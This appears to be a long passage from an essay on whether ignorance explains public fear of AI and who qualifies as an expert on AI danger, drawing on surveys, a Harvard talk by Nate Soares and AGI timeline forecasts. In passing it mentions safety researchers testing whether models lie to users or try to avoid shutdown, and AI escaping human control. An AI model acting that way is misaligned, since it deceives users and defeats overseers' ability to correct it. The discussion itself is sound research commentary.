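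Students who had taken AI training were less anxious than those who hadn't, but only by 2.3 points on a scale from 21 to 147, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated their AI literacy just 2.4 points higher, on a scale from 12 to 84. Given the overall link between literacy and anxiety, we would expect a literacy gap that small to come with an anxiety gap of only about 1.8 points. The training was too weak, or too badly remembered, to test whether teaching people about AI makes them less anxious. Prior training made no significant difference to the Turkish trainee teachers' anxiety either.

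Tully and colleagues provide a better test of premise 2, because they measured knowledge with questions that had right answers and asked about fears for humanity as a whole. These included fears that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who knew less were more afraid, as the premise predicts, but each extra correct answer was associated with only 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale. On average, someone who got all 17 questions right would be about a third of a point less afraid than someone with the median score of 13.

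People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it, but they were also keener on AI products and services. When the researchers polled four groups of people, between 64% and 74% of each predicted that those who know more about AI want to use it more. Tully and colleagues favor the explanation that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and that the awe makes them want to use it. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary of the research for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel warn that education may reduce this enthusiasm. The enthusiasm doesn't fit the deficit model, which assumes that ignorance makes people reject a technology.

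The Clearer Thinking survey is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Travis M. concludes from it that a lack of knowledge is not the main cause of concern about AI, but self-ratings of knowledge can't show that. Four of the 403 participants, whom the website recruited online, described themselves as world-class experts on AI, which suggests that some people overrated themselves. Only one claimed to know nothing. If fear differs mainly between people who know almost nothing and people who know a great deal, a survey like this would probably miss the difference.

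The nine-point gap in the Chapman survey is less certain than it looks. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives the survey's margin of error as 3.79 points, and the margin for each smaller group is wider. In a survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, people who used AI every day at work were much less worried about their jobs, according to The Decoder, but using AI is different from knowing about it. Fear of losing the ability to think was highest in fields such as education and the arts (61%) and lowest in construction (39%). If education protected people from fear of AI, we'd expect teachers to be less afraid of this than builders.

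### Whether knowledge is the cause

Even if people who know more about AI are a little less afraid of it, their knowledge may not be the reason. People who dislike AI can avoid learning about it, while enthusiasts read about it and try new versions. David Brancaccio, a reporter who discussed the Chapman survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity leads to trust or people who like technology were optimistic from the start.

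The same doubt applies to comparisons between specialists and the public. Palm and colleagues cite a study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), which found that graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive about AI than other American adults. The students had presumably learned something that the public hadn't, but they had also chosen the field, which people who were frightened enough of AI might have avoided. Many also hoped to earn a living from it.

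Some of the apparent effect of knowing about AI may come from schooling, or from being good at tests. In one of Tully's studies, people's scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with their scores on questions about history, biology, geography and literature.

Palm and colleagues also describe work by Michael Horowitz and colleagues (2024), which found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and robotic surgery, but not autonomous weapons. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to reassure people about every use of AI. Perhaps these people had learned which uses to worry about, or perhaps they wanted better cars and saw no personal benefit in better weapons.

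Concern about AI rose as chatbots spread, most of all among young adults, who are among the most likely to use them. This suggests that experience of AI does not reduce fear by itself. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of Americans under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Pew's change of wording after 2021 may account for part of this, and so may alarming news. Young people might be even more worried if they had never used a chatbot, but the trend provides no evidence of this.

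Comparisons between countries also don't fit the deficit model. Tully and colleagues compared a 2021 index of AI skills in 27 countries with a survey of public attitudes. In countries with more skilled AI workers, people were less likely to say that AI products made their lives easier or did more good than harm. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy. But a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows very little about AI, so this is weak evidence about what happens when an individual learns more.

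### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

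In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

This makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, while 29 chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one. The average, counting each range at its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

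| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the self-described experts moved up. The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments before, and people shouldn't change their minds again over evidence they have already counted, whether it is good or bad. So the result may not mean that the experts found the arguments weak. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models pick up human values from human writing. With only ten experts, the result could also be due to chance. If they were as likely to move up as people with a great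 deal of familiarity with AI, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none did.

The answers before the talk are more useful for testing premise 2. At that point, people who had read a lot about the arguments were not significantly more or less worried than people who had read little. By the end of the evening, those who knew more were less worried, with a correlation of −0.25. A survey taken only then would have matched the deficit model's prediction. But the gap had opened because newcomers had become more afraid, while hardly anyone had become calmer.

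We can't infer from the event how the public would react. The audience chose to attend an evening talk about human extinction. Of those who answered both surveys, 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and they may have reacted differently. No comparison group heard a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it.

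The main talk also presented only one side. Kestin raised objections, but no rival speaker got 13 minutes to make the opposite case. Soares had a book to promote and a cause to advance, and he then co-wrote the study of his own talk with his interviewer. They report the result for experts, which is unfavorable to the talk, and list most of these weaknesses themselves. But a study by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

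### Learning and persuasion

A randomised experiment can remove self-selection, because the researchers decide who reads what. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, saying, for example, that nobody understands how they "think", while others made the same points in plainer language. Another group read articles that warned of severe dangers and compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including some about whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers kept only the 815 people who passed a reading test.

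The human terms made little or no difference to people's views. This counts against one version of the ignorance claim, that people fear AI because journalists describe software as if it were a mind. Years of such language might still have an effect that one session doesn't. The warnings, however, changed people's views substantially. Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes found something similar when they exposed people to stories about existential risk, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). People became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI already causes.

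So hearing the case for danger tends to make people more afraid, at least for a while, but simply describing possible harms may not. The Clearer Thinking participants read short accounts of 16 possible harms, including superintelligence, and Travis M. reports that this didn't raise their concern. They probably already knew about many of those harms, such as scams and deepfakes.

None of these experiments tests the deficit model properly. To do that, researchers would have to teach a random half of their participants how AI works, then compare the two halves' fear some months later. Hou and colleagues came closest with their neutral articles, but they had no group that read nothing.

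Telling learning from persuasion is harder, since both can change a person's mind and make her more confident. At Harvard, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale in little more than an hour. Across the audience, people whose estimates moved also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a skilful argument for a false conclusion would probably have made people more confident too.

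Suppose an equally skilled sceptic had given the talk and the newcomers had gone home with lower estimates. Their views would then have depended on who happened to be speaking, which is close to what Kahane means by an off-track process. A good speaker could move an audience almost as easily if AI were safe as if it were dangerous, so the change in their estimates is hardly evidence of danger by itself. The survey doesn't show whether Soares is right, so an outsider who wants to know has to look at his arguments.

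The same test applies to lessons that make people less afraid. If customers feel calmer after an AI company's training course, they may have learned that the product is safer than they thought, or they may have been reassured by friendly instructors who never mentioned the risks.

### What deliberation could add

Deliberative polls try to address both self-selection and one-sided information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its steps. Pollsters question a random sample of citizens and then give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The pollsters then ask the original questions again. Average opinions often shift substantially, participants learn new facts, and on some complicated policy questions political opponents move closer together.

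Compared with Kahan's, that last finding suggests that knowledge may divide people less when they acquire it alongside opponents. But it comes from deliberation on subjects other than AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes public discussions of what rules AI assistants should follow, in which researchers used Fishkin's before-and-after design. Afterward, more participants said that the public had useful insights to offer, and support for a proposed policy grew once they had gone through it clause by clause. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone had become more or less afraid of AI.

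A deliberative poll on the danger itself would test premise 3 much more fairly than anything described so far. A random sample of people would hear Soares and an equally able opponent, and read material that both accepted as accurate. If the participants became less afraid, those who blame the fear on ignorance would have real evidence for their claim. If the participants became more afraid, those critics would have to give up the claim or find fault with the poll.

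### How much of the fear ignorance could explain

The existing figures put a rough limit on how much of the fear ignorance could explain. In the Chapman survey, 51.9% of Americans were afraid that AI would harm the political process, against 46% of weekly users. Even if experience caused the whole difference, with no self-selection, turning every American into a weekly user would reduce the share who were afraid by about six points, and nearly half the country would still be afraid. Scores on Tully's test account for little more than 1% of the variation in fear of AI's impact on humanity. Better tests, especially ones that covered the arguments about risk, might show a stronger link, but general knowledge of AI seems to have little to do with how much people fear it.

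The three premises together also don't imply that anyone should discount the fear, unless whatever calms people is relevant to the danger. Suppose a nurse worries about the AI system that her hospital uses to read scans. She might stop worrying because she has learned how often doctors check its results, which is a reason to be calmer about the scans, or merely because she has got used to seeing it on the screen, which is no reason to trust it more. Either way, she has learned nothing about whether companies will be able to control much more powerful systems.

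## Who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI

A radiologist who has compared an AI system's readings with thousands of her own can tell a worried nurse how often it misses a tumour, but she may know no more than the nurse about whether companies will be able to control much more powerful systems. Calling her an "AI expert" would hide which of these questions her experience qualifies her to answer.

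An expert on a question is someone who can reliably answer it better than a layperson can. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that expertise comes from experience and training and leads to "superior, reproducible performance". An investor who once made a lucky purchase doesn't qualify, because he can't reliably repeat it. A professorship, a prize or a good reputation may be a sign of expertise, but a person can have all three and still answer a particular question badly.

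Reputation is most reliable as a sign of expertise when colleagues can see the results of a person's work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes firefighters who say that a fire wouldn't have spread as far if a different captain had been in charge. They have watched both captains at work, so their opinion is worth having. Nobody has watched a colleague prevent an AI catastrophe, so a reputation for good judgement about such catastrophes must come from something else.

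In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) also separates expertise from social standing, but he defines it as having enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. On this definition, a whole field of experts could interpret its evidence skilfully and still be wrong because the evidence was incomplete. This is a fair way to judge a scientist's work, but reliability matters more to a layperson who wants to know how dangerous AI is, because she needs an answer that is likely to be true.

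### Five questions in one

Being good at one part of a subject doesn't make someone good at the rest. *Domain General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) gives the example of musicians, who may play well from memory but sight-read or improvise poorly. Similarly, "Is AI dangerous?" contains at least five questions, and different people have a claim to answer each.

| Question | Example | Who has a claim to answer |
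|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do? | Can a model break into a hospital's computers? | People who build and test models, computer security specialists |
| How fast will they improve? | When will one be able to do a month's research alone? | AI engineers, economists of technology, forecasters |
| Can people control them? | Would a system accept being switched off? | Safety researchers, security engineers |
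| How will institutions respond? | Would a government stop a release? | Political scientists, lawyers, officials, historians of other dangerous technologies |
| What harm is acceptable? | Is a 1% risk of disaster worth faster medical research? | Everyone who would bear the risk, with help from philosophers and economists |

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it requires evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The danger of AI is also a hybridized question, and someone who knows one part of it very well can still be badly wrong about the whole.

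Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: someone builds a very capable system, its makers lose control of it, and institutions fail to stop it in time. The chance of catastrophe is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. An engineer knows that the chance of losing control is exactly 20%, but she can say only that the chance of each other step is between 10% and 90%. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe could be as low as 0.2% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1) or as high as about 16% (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9). The higher figure is 81 times the lower one, even though she knows the chance of one step exactly.

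Which harms are acceptable depends partly on values, so technical skill can't settle the question. An economist can estimate how many people would die because of a delay in medical research, and a philosopher can point out that someone's views on risk contradict each other. But the people who would bear the risk have a claim to decide whether to take it, even if they know less than an engineer.

### When experience makes people reliable

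Psychologists used to disagree about how competent experts are. Those who studied decisions kept finding flawed judgements, while those who studied thinking and memory were impressed by experts' skill. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the two groups had studied different professions. The first mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Shanteau concluded that competence depends partly on the task, so a knowledgeable, clever and careful person can still do badly if the task is unsuitable.

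According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled professionals, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, though at first they couldn't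 tell researchers how. They had seen enough sick babies to recognise the early signs of illness. Share traders lack such reliable cues, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, its price would have risen already.

Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein cite a study in which Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts of political and economic events for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have worked out how it would have differed.

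Building AI models meets the conditions for developing expert judgement fairly well. An engineer changes how a model learns, runs a test and often sees within days whether the model has improved. After years of this, she can learn which changes tend to work. Her judgement should be good for models like those she has built, but less reliable for a model with abilities that none of them had.

Forecasts about the next few months also produce feedback, since anyone can check whether a system passed a given test by a given date. A forecaster who answers hundreds of such questions can find out whether the events he called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. He will often be wrong even if he is skilled. Kahneman and Klein hold that people can become skilled at poker, even though good players lose many hands.

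Nobody can practise predicting human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to learn from it. Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide feedback mostly about present systems and the people who guard them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, staff at an AI company that releases ten models without a disaster may conclude that their safety checks work, when the models were too weak to do much damage. A critic who predicted disaster each time may attribute each safe release to luck, and could be just as wrong.

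This applies most directly to intuition, but people can also reason about things that have never happened. Astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth years before it arrives, because they have tested the laws of motion on countless other objects. Some arguments about AI catastrophe have this form, and a person doesn't need a long record of successful predictions to follow them. But there are no comparably well-tested laws for how AI systems far more capable than today's will behave, so the conclusions depend much more on the assumptions.

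An expert's confidence doesn't show whether a judgement falls within her skill. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, so an engineer who has been right for years about what models can learn may feel equally sure about what a parliament will do.

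### Trespassing and conversing

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless work. Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases like this, where an expert in one field passes judgement in another without the necessary evidence or skills. Ballantyne objects to trespassers holding confident opinions on another field's questions, but not to their looking into them.

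An expert who trespasses on another field might defend herself by saying that the other field isn't relevant, that her own evidence settles the question, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks people can rarely rely on any of these defenses. An AI engineer who thinks politics is irrelevant to the danger would have to explain why laws and inspections couldn't change what companies release. If her own evidence settled the question, it would be odd that so many well-informed people still disagreed.

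Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light. Half of them first heard an explanation of this effect. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit the target again. But changing the depth barely changes the task, whereas predicting a government's behaviour is very different from designing a neural network (a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns from examples). Ballantyne adds that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

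People on both sides of the argument about AI make claims outside their expertise. Examples include a computer scientist who declares that governments will never agree on safety rules and a political scientist who assures people that engineers will fix any faults. Either could avoid this by speaking conditionally. The computer scientist might say that if governments do nothing, a certain kind of system will probably escape its makers' control, and leave others to judge what governments will do.

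Rules against trespassing can also protect people who don't deserve it. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, discusses who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. A profession could claim a question as its own without being good at answering it, then dismiss every outsider as unqualified. Ballantyne accepts that outsiders can ignore a field whose methods don't work, such as astrology, but he warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than being right about it. So the complaint that someone is "not an AI researcher" matters only if AI researchers have relevant evidence or skills that the person lacks. They clearly do on how models learn, but not on whether Congress will pass a law.

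People can still learn a great deal about a field without working in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently with those who do. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He couldn't have run their experiments, but in one test, researchers in the field compared his answers to technical questions with a physicist's, and most couldn't tell which were his.

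A policy researcher who has spent years talking to AI engineers may have interactional expertise of this kind. She can notice when a politician misunderstands a test result or an engineer misunderstands a law, so she is useful for a question that spans several fields. But Collins and Evans were describing fluency gained through long immersion, which doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the engineers' views about catastrophe are unreliable, she may only have learned to repeat them well.

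### Whether anyone studies the whole question

Some people argue that there are no real experts on when very powerful AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky (2021), who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI timelines* that there was no robust expert consensus on when "transformative" AI would come because no established field was devoted to the question. By "transformative" he meant powerful enough to change society profoundly. His own forecasts therefore had no expert consensus to support or contradict them. AI researchers were the obvious candidates for expertise, but their job was to build systems rather than to forecast when systems would transform the world.

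Many people are experts on parts of the question. Holden Karnofsky's forecast of AI timelines drew on technical reports from Open Philanthropy, including one that estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, which neuroscientists can help assess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which looked for faults in his essay, concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports behind the forecast. That review makes the forecast more than an amateur's guess, but a neuroscientist who approves the estimate about brains hasn't approved the whole forecast, which also depends on spending, computer chips and how the different estimates fit together.

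If, as Karnofsky argues, no field has earned authority over the question, then sceptics who confidently predict that transformative AI is centuries away lack authority too. His description is less accurate than it was, because more people have taken up AI forecasting as a job since 2021. But these forecasters still need time to find out whether their methods work, and they can't check predictions about 2050 until then.

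### Five people who might be experts

A computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks understands how such systems learn as well as almost anyone, and decades of experiments have given him plenty of feedback. He may have believed in neural networks when most of his colleagues had given up on them. That counts in his favour, but it was one long-range prediction, and with many researchers backing different approaches, some were bound to be right. His opinion that a certain training method could produce dangerous behaviour deserves more weight than his opinion about how many years politicians have left to act.

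Safety researchers have the strongest claim to expertise on whether AI can be controlled. They might test whether a model lies to its users or tries to avoid being switched off. They can then describe how a stronger system might go wrong, much as people do in Klein's "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. But describing a failure is easier than estimating its probability, and researchers can't experiment on the systems people fear most, because those don't exist. Some researchers may also have entered the field because they were already worried.

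Suppose a superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, has never written code. In Ballantyne's terms, he may have skills that carry over, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, but lack the evidence, which he has to get from specialists. Given good information, he could predict better than they can whether a law will pass this year or an AI system will meet some target by December. But his record can't show how well he predicts events thirty years away.

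A labour economist can study what happened to wages and employment after earlier machines arrived, and she can soon check her forecasts for next year against official statistics. This makes her a better guide to job losses than most AI engineers, who may know that a program can do a task but not whether employers will use it to replace people. But she depends on the engineers to tell her what the next generation of systems will do, and she is a layperson on the question of whether AI could escape human control.

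The fifth person is a translator who now corrects machine translations all day. She has no credentials in AI, but she sees the system's mistakes every hour, knows which ones a customer would miss, and knows what has happened to her pay. She may know better than the engineer who built the system how well it handles the contracts she works on. But her experience in one office isn't enough to judge whether translation will survive as a profession, and it has almost no bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

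### How far experts and the public differ

Surveys usually pick experts by occupation, which is much easier to establish than which questions they can answer reliably. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults, all surveyed between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

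Pew drew its experts from people who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS, a leading research conference, and a conference on fairness and accountability, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and the AI and Big Data Expo. A mathematician who studies how models learn and a bank executive who gave a talk on using them could both count as experts. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about one in eight responded.

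The experts' answers in Pew Research Center's study may not represent AI experts as a whole. Pew can adjust a sample of the public to match the population's known mix of age, sex and other traits, but nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession. In Pew's *Q&A* about the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy said the results represented only the experts who responded.

Who those people were makes a large difference to the gap:

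| Experts counted | View | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | AI will have a positive effect on the US | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Men | AI will have a positive effect on the US | 63% | 17% | 46 |
| Women | AI will have a positive effect on the US | 36% | 17% | 19 |
| All | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
| At universities | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 1 |
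| At companies | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 39% | 59% | 20 |

The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women and each sex's views had stayed the same, just under 50% would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. Women in the field were still three times as likely to expect a good effect as women in the general public, 12% of whom did.

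Pew's figures don't explain why men and women in the field disagree. The two groups may do different kinds of work, or women may have seen more of the problems. When Pew asked the experts how well the people who design AI take various groups' perspectives into account, 75% said they do so at least somewhat well for men, and 44% said the same for women.

The split by employer matters more for the argument about public fear. Academics distrusted the companies about as much as the public did, while people who worked in business distrusted them much less. They may have seen careful safety work that outsiders never hear about, or they may be inclined to think well of their employers. A survey of university researchers alone would have suggested that experts in general share the public's distrust.

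Experts and the public also agreed on several dangers. Inaccurate information from AI highly concerned 70% of experts and 66% of the public, and biased decisions highly concerned 55% of each group. Majorities of both were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. They differed most on how good AI would be for people and the country. The experts' position may have affected their answers here, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Many experts earn a living from AI, so it could benefit them as they expect without benefiting everyone else.

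The 39-point gap doesn't measure how mistaken the public is. How a technology will affect a whole country over 20 years is the kind of long-range question on which Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers, and speaking at a conference provides no feedback on it. Both surveys also took place two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show what either group thinks now.

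The experts were less worried than the public about jobs overall but more pessimistic about some occupations. While 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, only 39% of the experts did. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who worried about self-driving trucks on Interstate 35, was closer to the experts than to most other Americans. Pew's experts were well placed to judge whether trucks would be able to drive themselves. But the number of drivers who would lose their jobs also depends on freight prices, insurance and the law, which a labour economist or Theusch might understand better.

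## When experts expect advanced AI, and how accurate forecasts have been

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is more selective than Pew in choosing experts to survey. It writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published in a few leading conferences and journals, and asks when machines will be able to do all the work people do. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time.

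The newest survey answers date from December 2024, though AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The researchers kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. AI Impacts defines this as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

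In 2016 researchers answered the same question with a date of 2061, which was 45 years away. The 2042 date was only 18 years away when researchers gave it. Nearly all of the change came after 2022, when the date was still about 2060. By October 2023 it was 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which gave researchers good reason to revise their forecasts. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so some of the difference may come from asking different people.

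About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 didn't reply. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that people who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The most useful check on the dates involves researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. They were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the date would probably have been slightly earlier if they had replied as often as everyone else.

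Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less of their research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. The survey may therefore miss some of the people who expect advanced AI soonest. Those people may be better at foreseeing progress, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism.

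The headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, making judgement calls at both steps. For example, a few extreme answers affect an average more than a median.

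### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, which it calls "full automation of labour". An occupation is fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

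| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These are the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability, and they are very hard to reconcile. An occupation seems to be either a collection of tasks or one large task, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in 2023 researchers put it 69 years later. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't be explained by more cautious people having answered one of them. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expected humanity to have AI that did everything better and then leave it unused for generations.

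"Task" may suggest something short with a clear end, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" may suggest the work of a surgeon or a teacher, with years of responsibility and constant exceptions. Thinking about jobs may also lead people to consider laws, trade unions and customers, even though the instructions exclude them. Alternatively, many respondents may never have settled on a date and made one up on the spot. The survey can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to show both questions to the same researchers, point out the conflict and see which date they changed.

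In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by more than five times as much. A newspaper report that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore reflects the question's wording as well as researchers' beliefs. Even if the wording skews the dates, changes in answers to the same question can still show that beliefs have changed. The dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, so the surveys are better evidence that researchers now expect faster progress than they are for any particular year.

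Some researchers think AGI already exists under a less demanding definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is too small to put much weight on, but fewer would probably have said the same of a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people.

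### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started it in the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys are meant to find out what these groups believe about AI and why. Panellists give numerical forecasts, often with a range around them, and many explain their reasoning in writing. Some questions are about the next few months, so the institute can check who was right.

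For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI under a strict definition. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the system had to be on sale and meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (one better than 90% of their peers in 2025) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
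- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but couldn't match good court interpreters wouldn't count. A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance but allows a system to fall short of it on some tasks.

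The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the "if" and makes AGI sound about seven years closer than they think. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the chance rose steadily between those years, it would reach 50% in around 2057.

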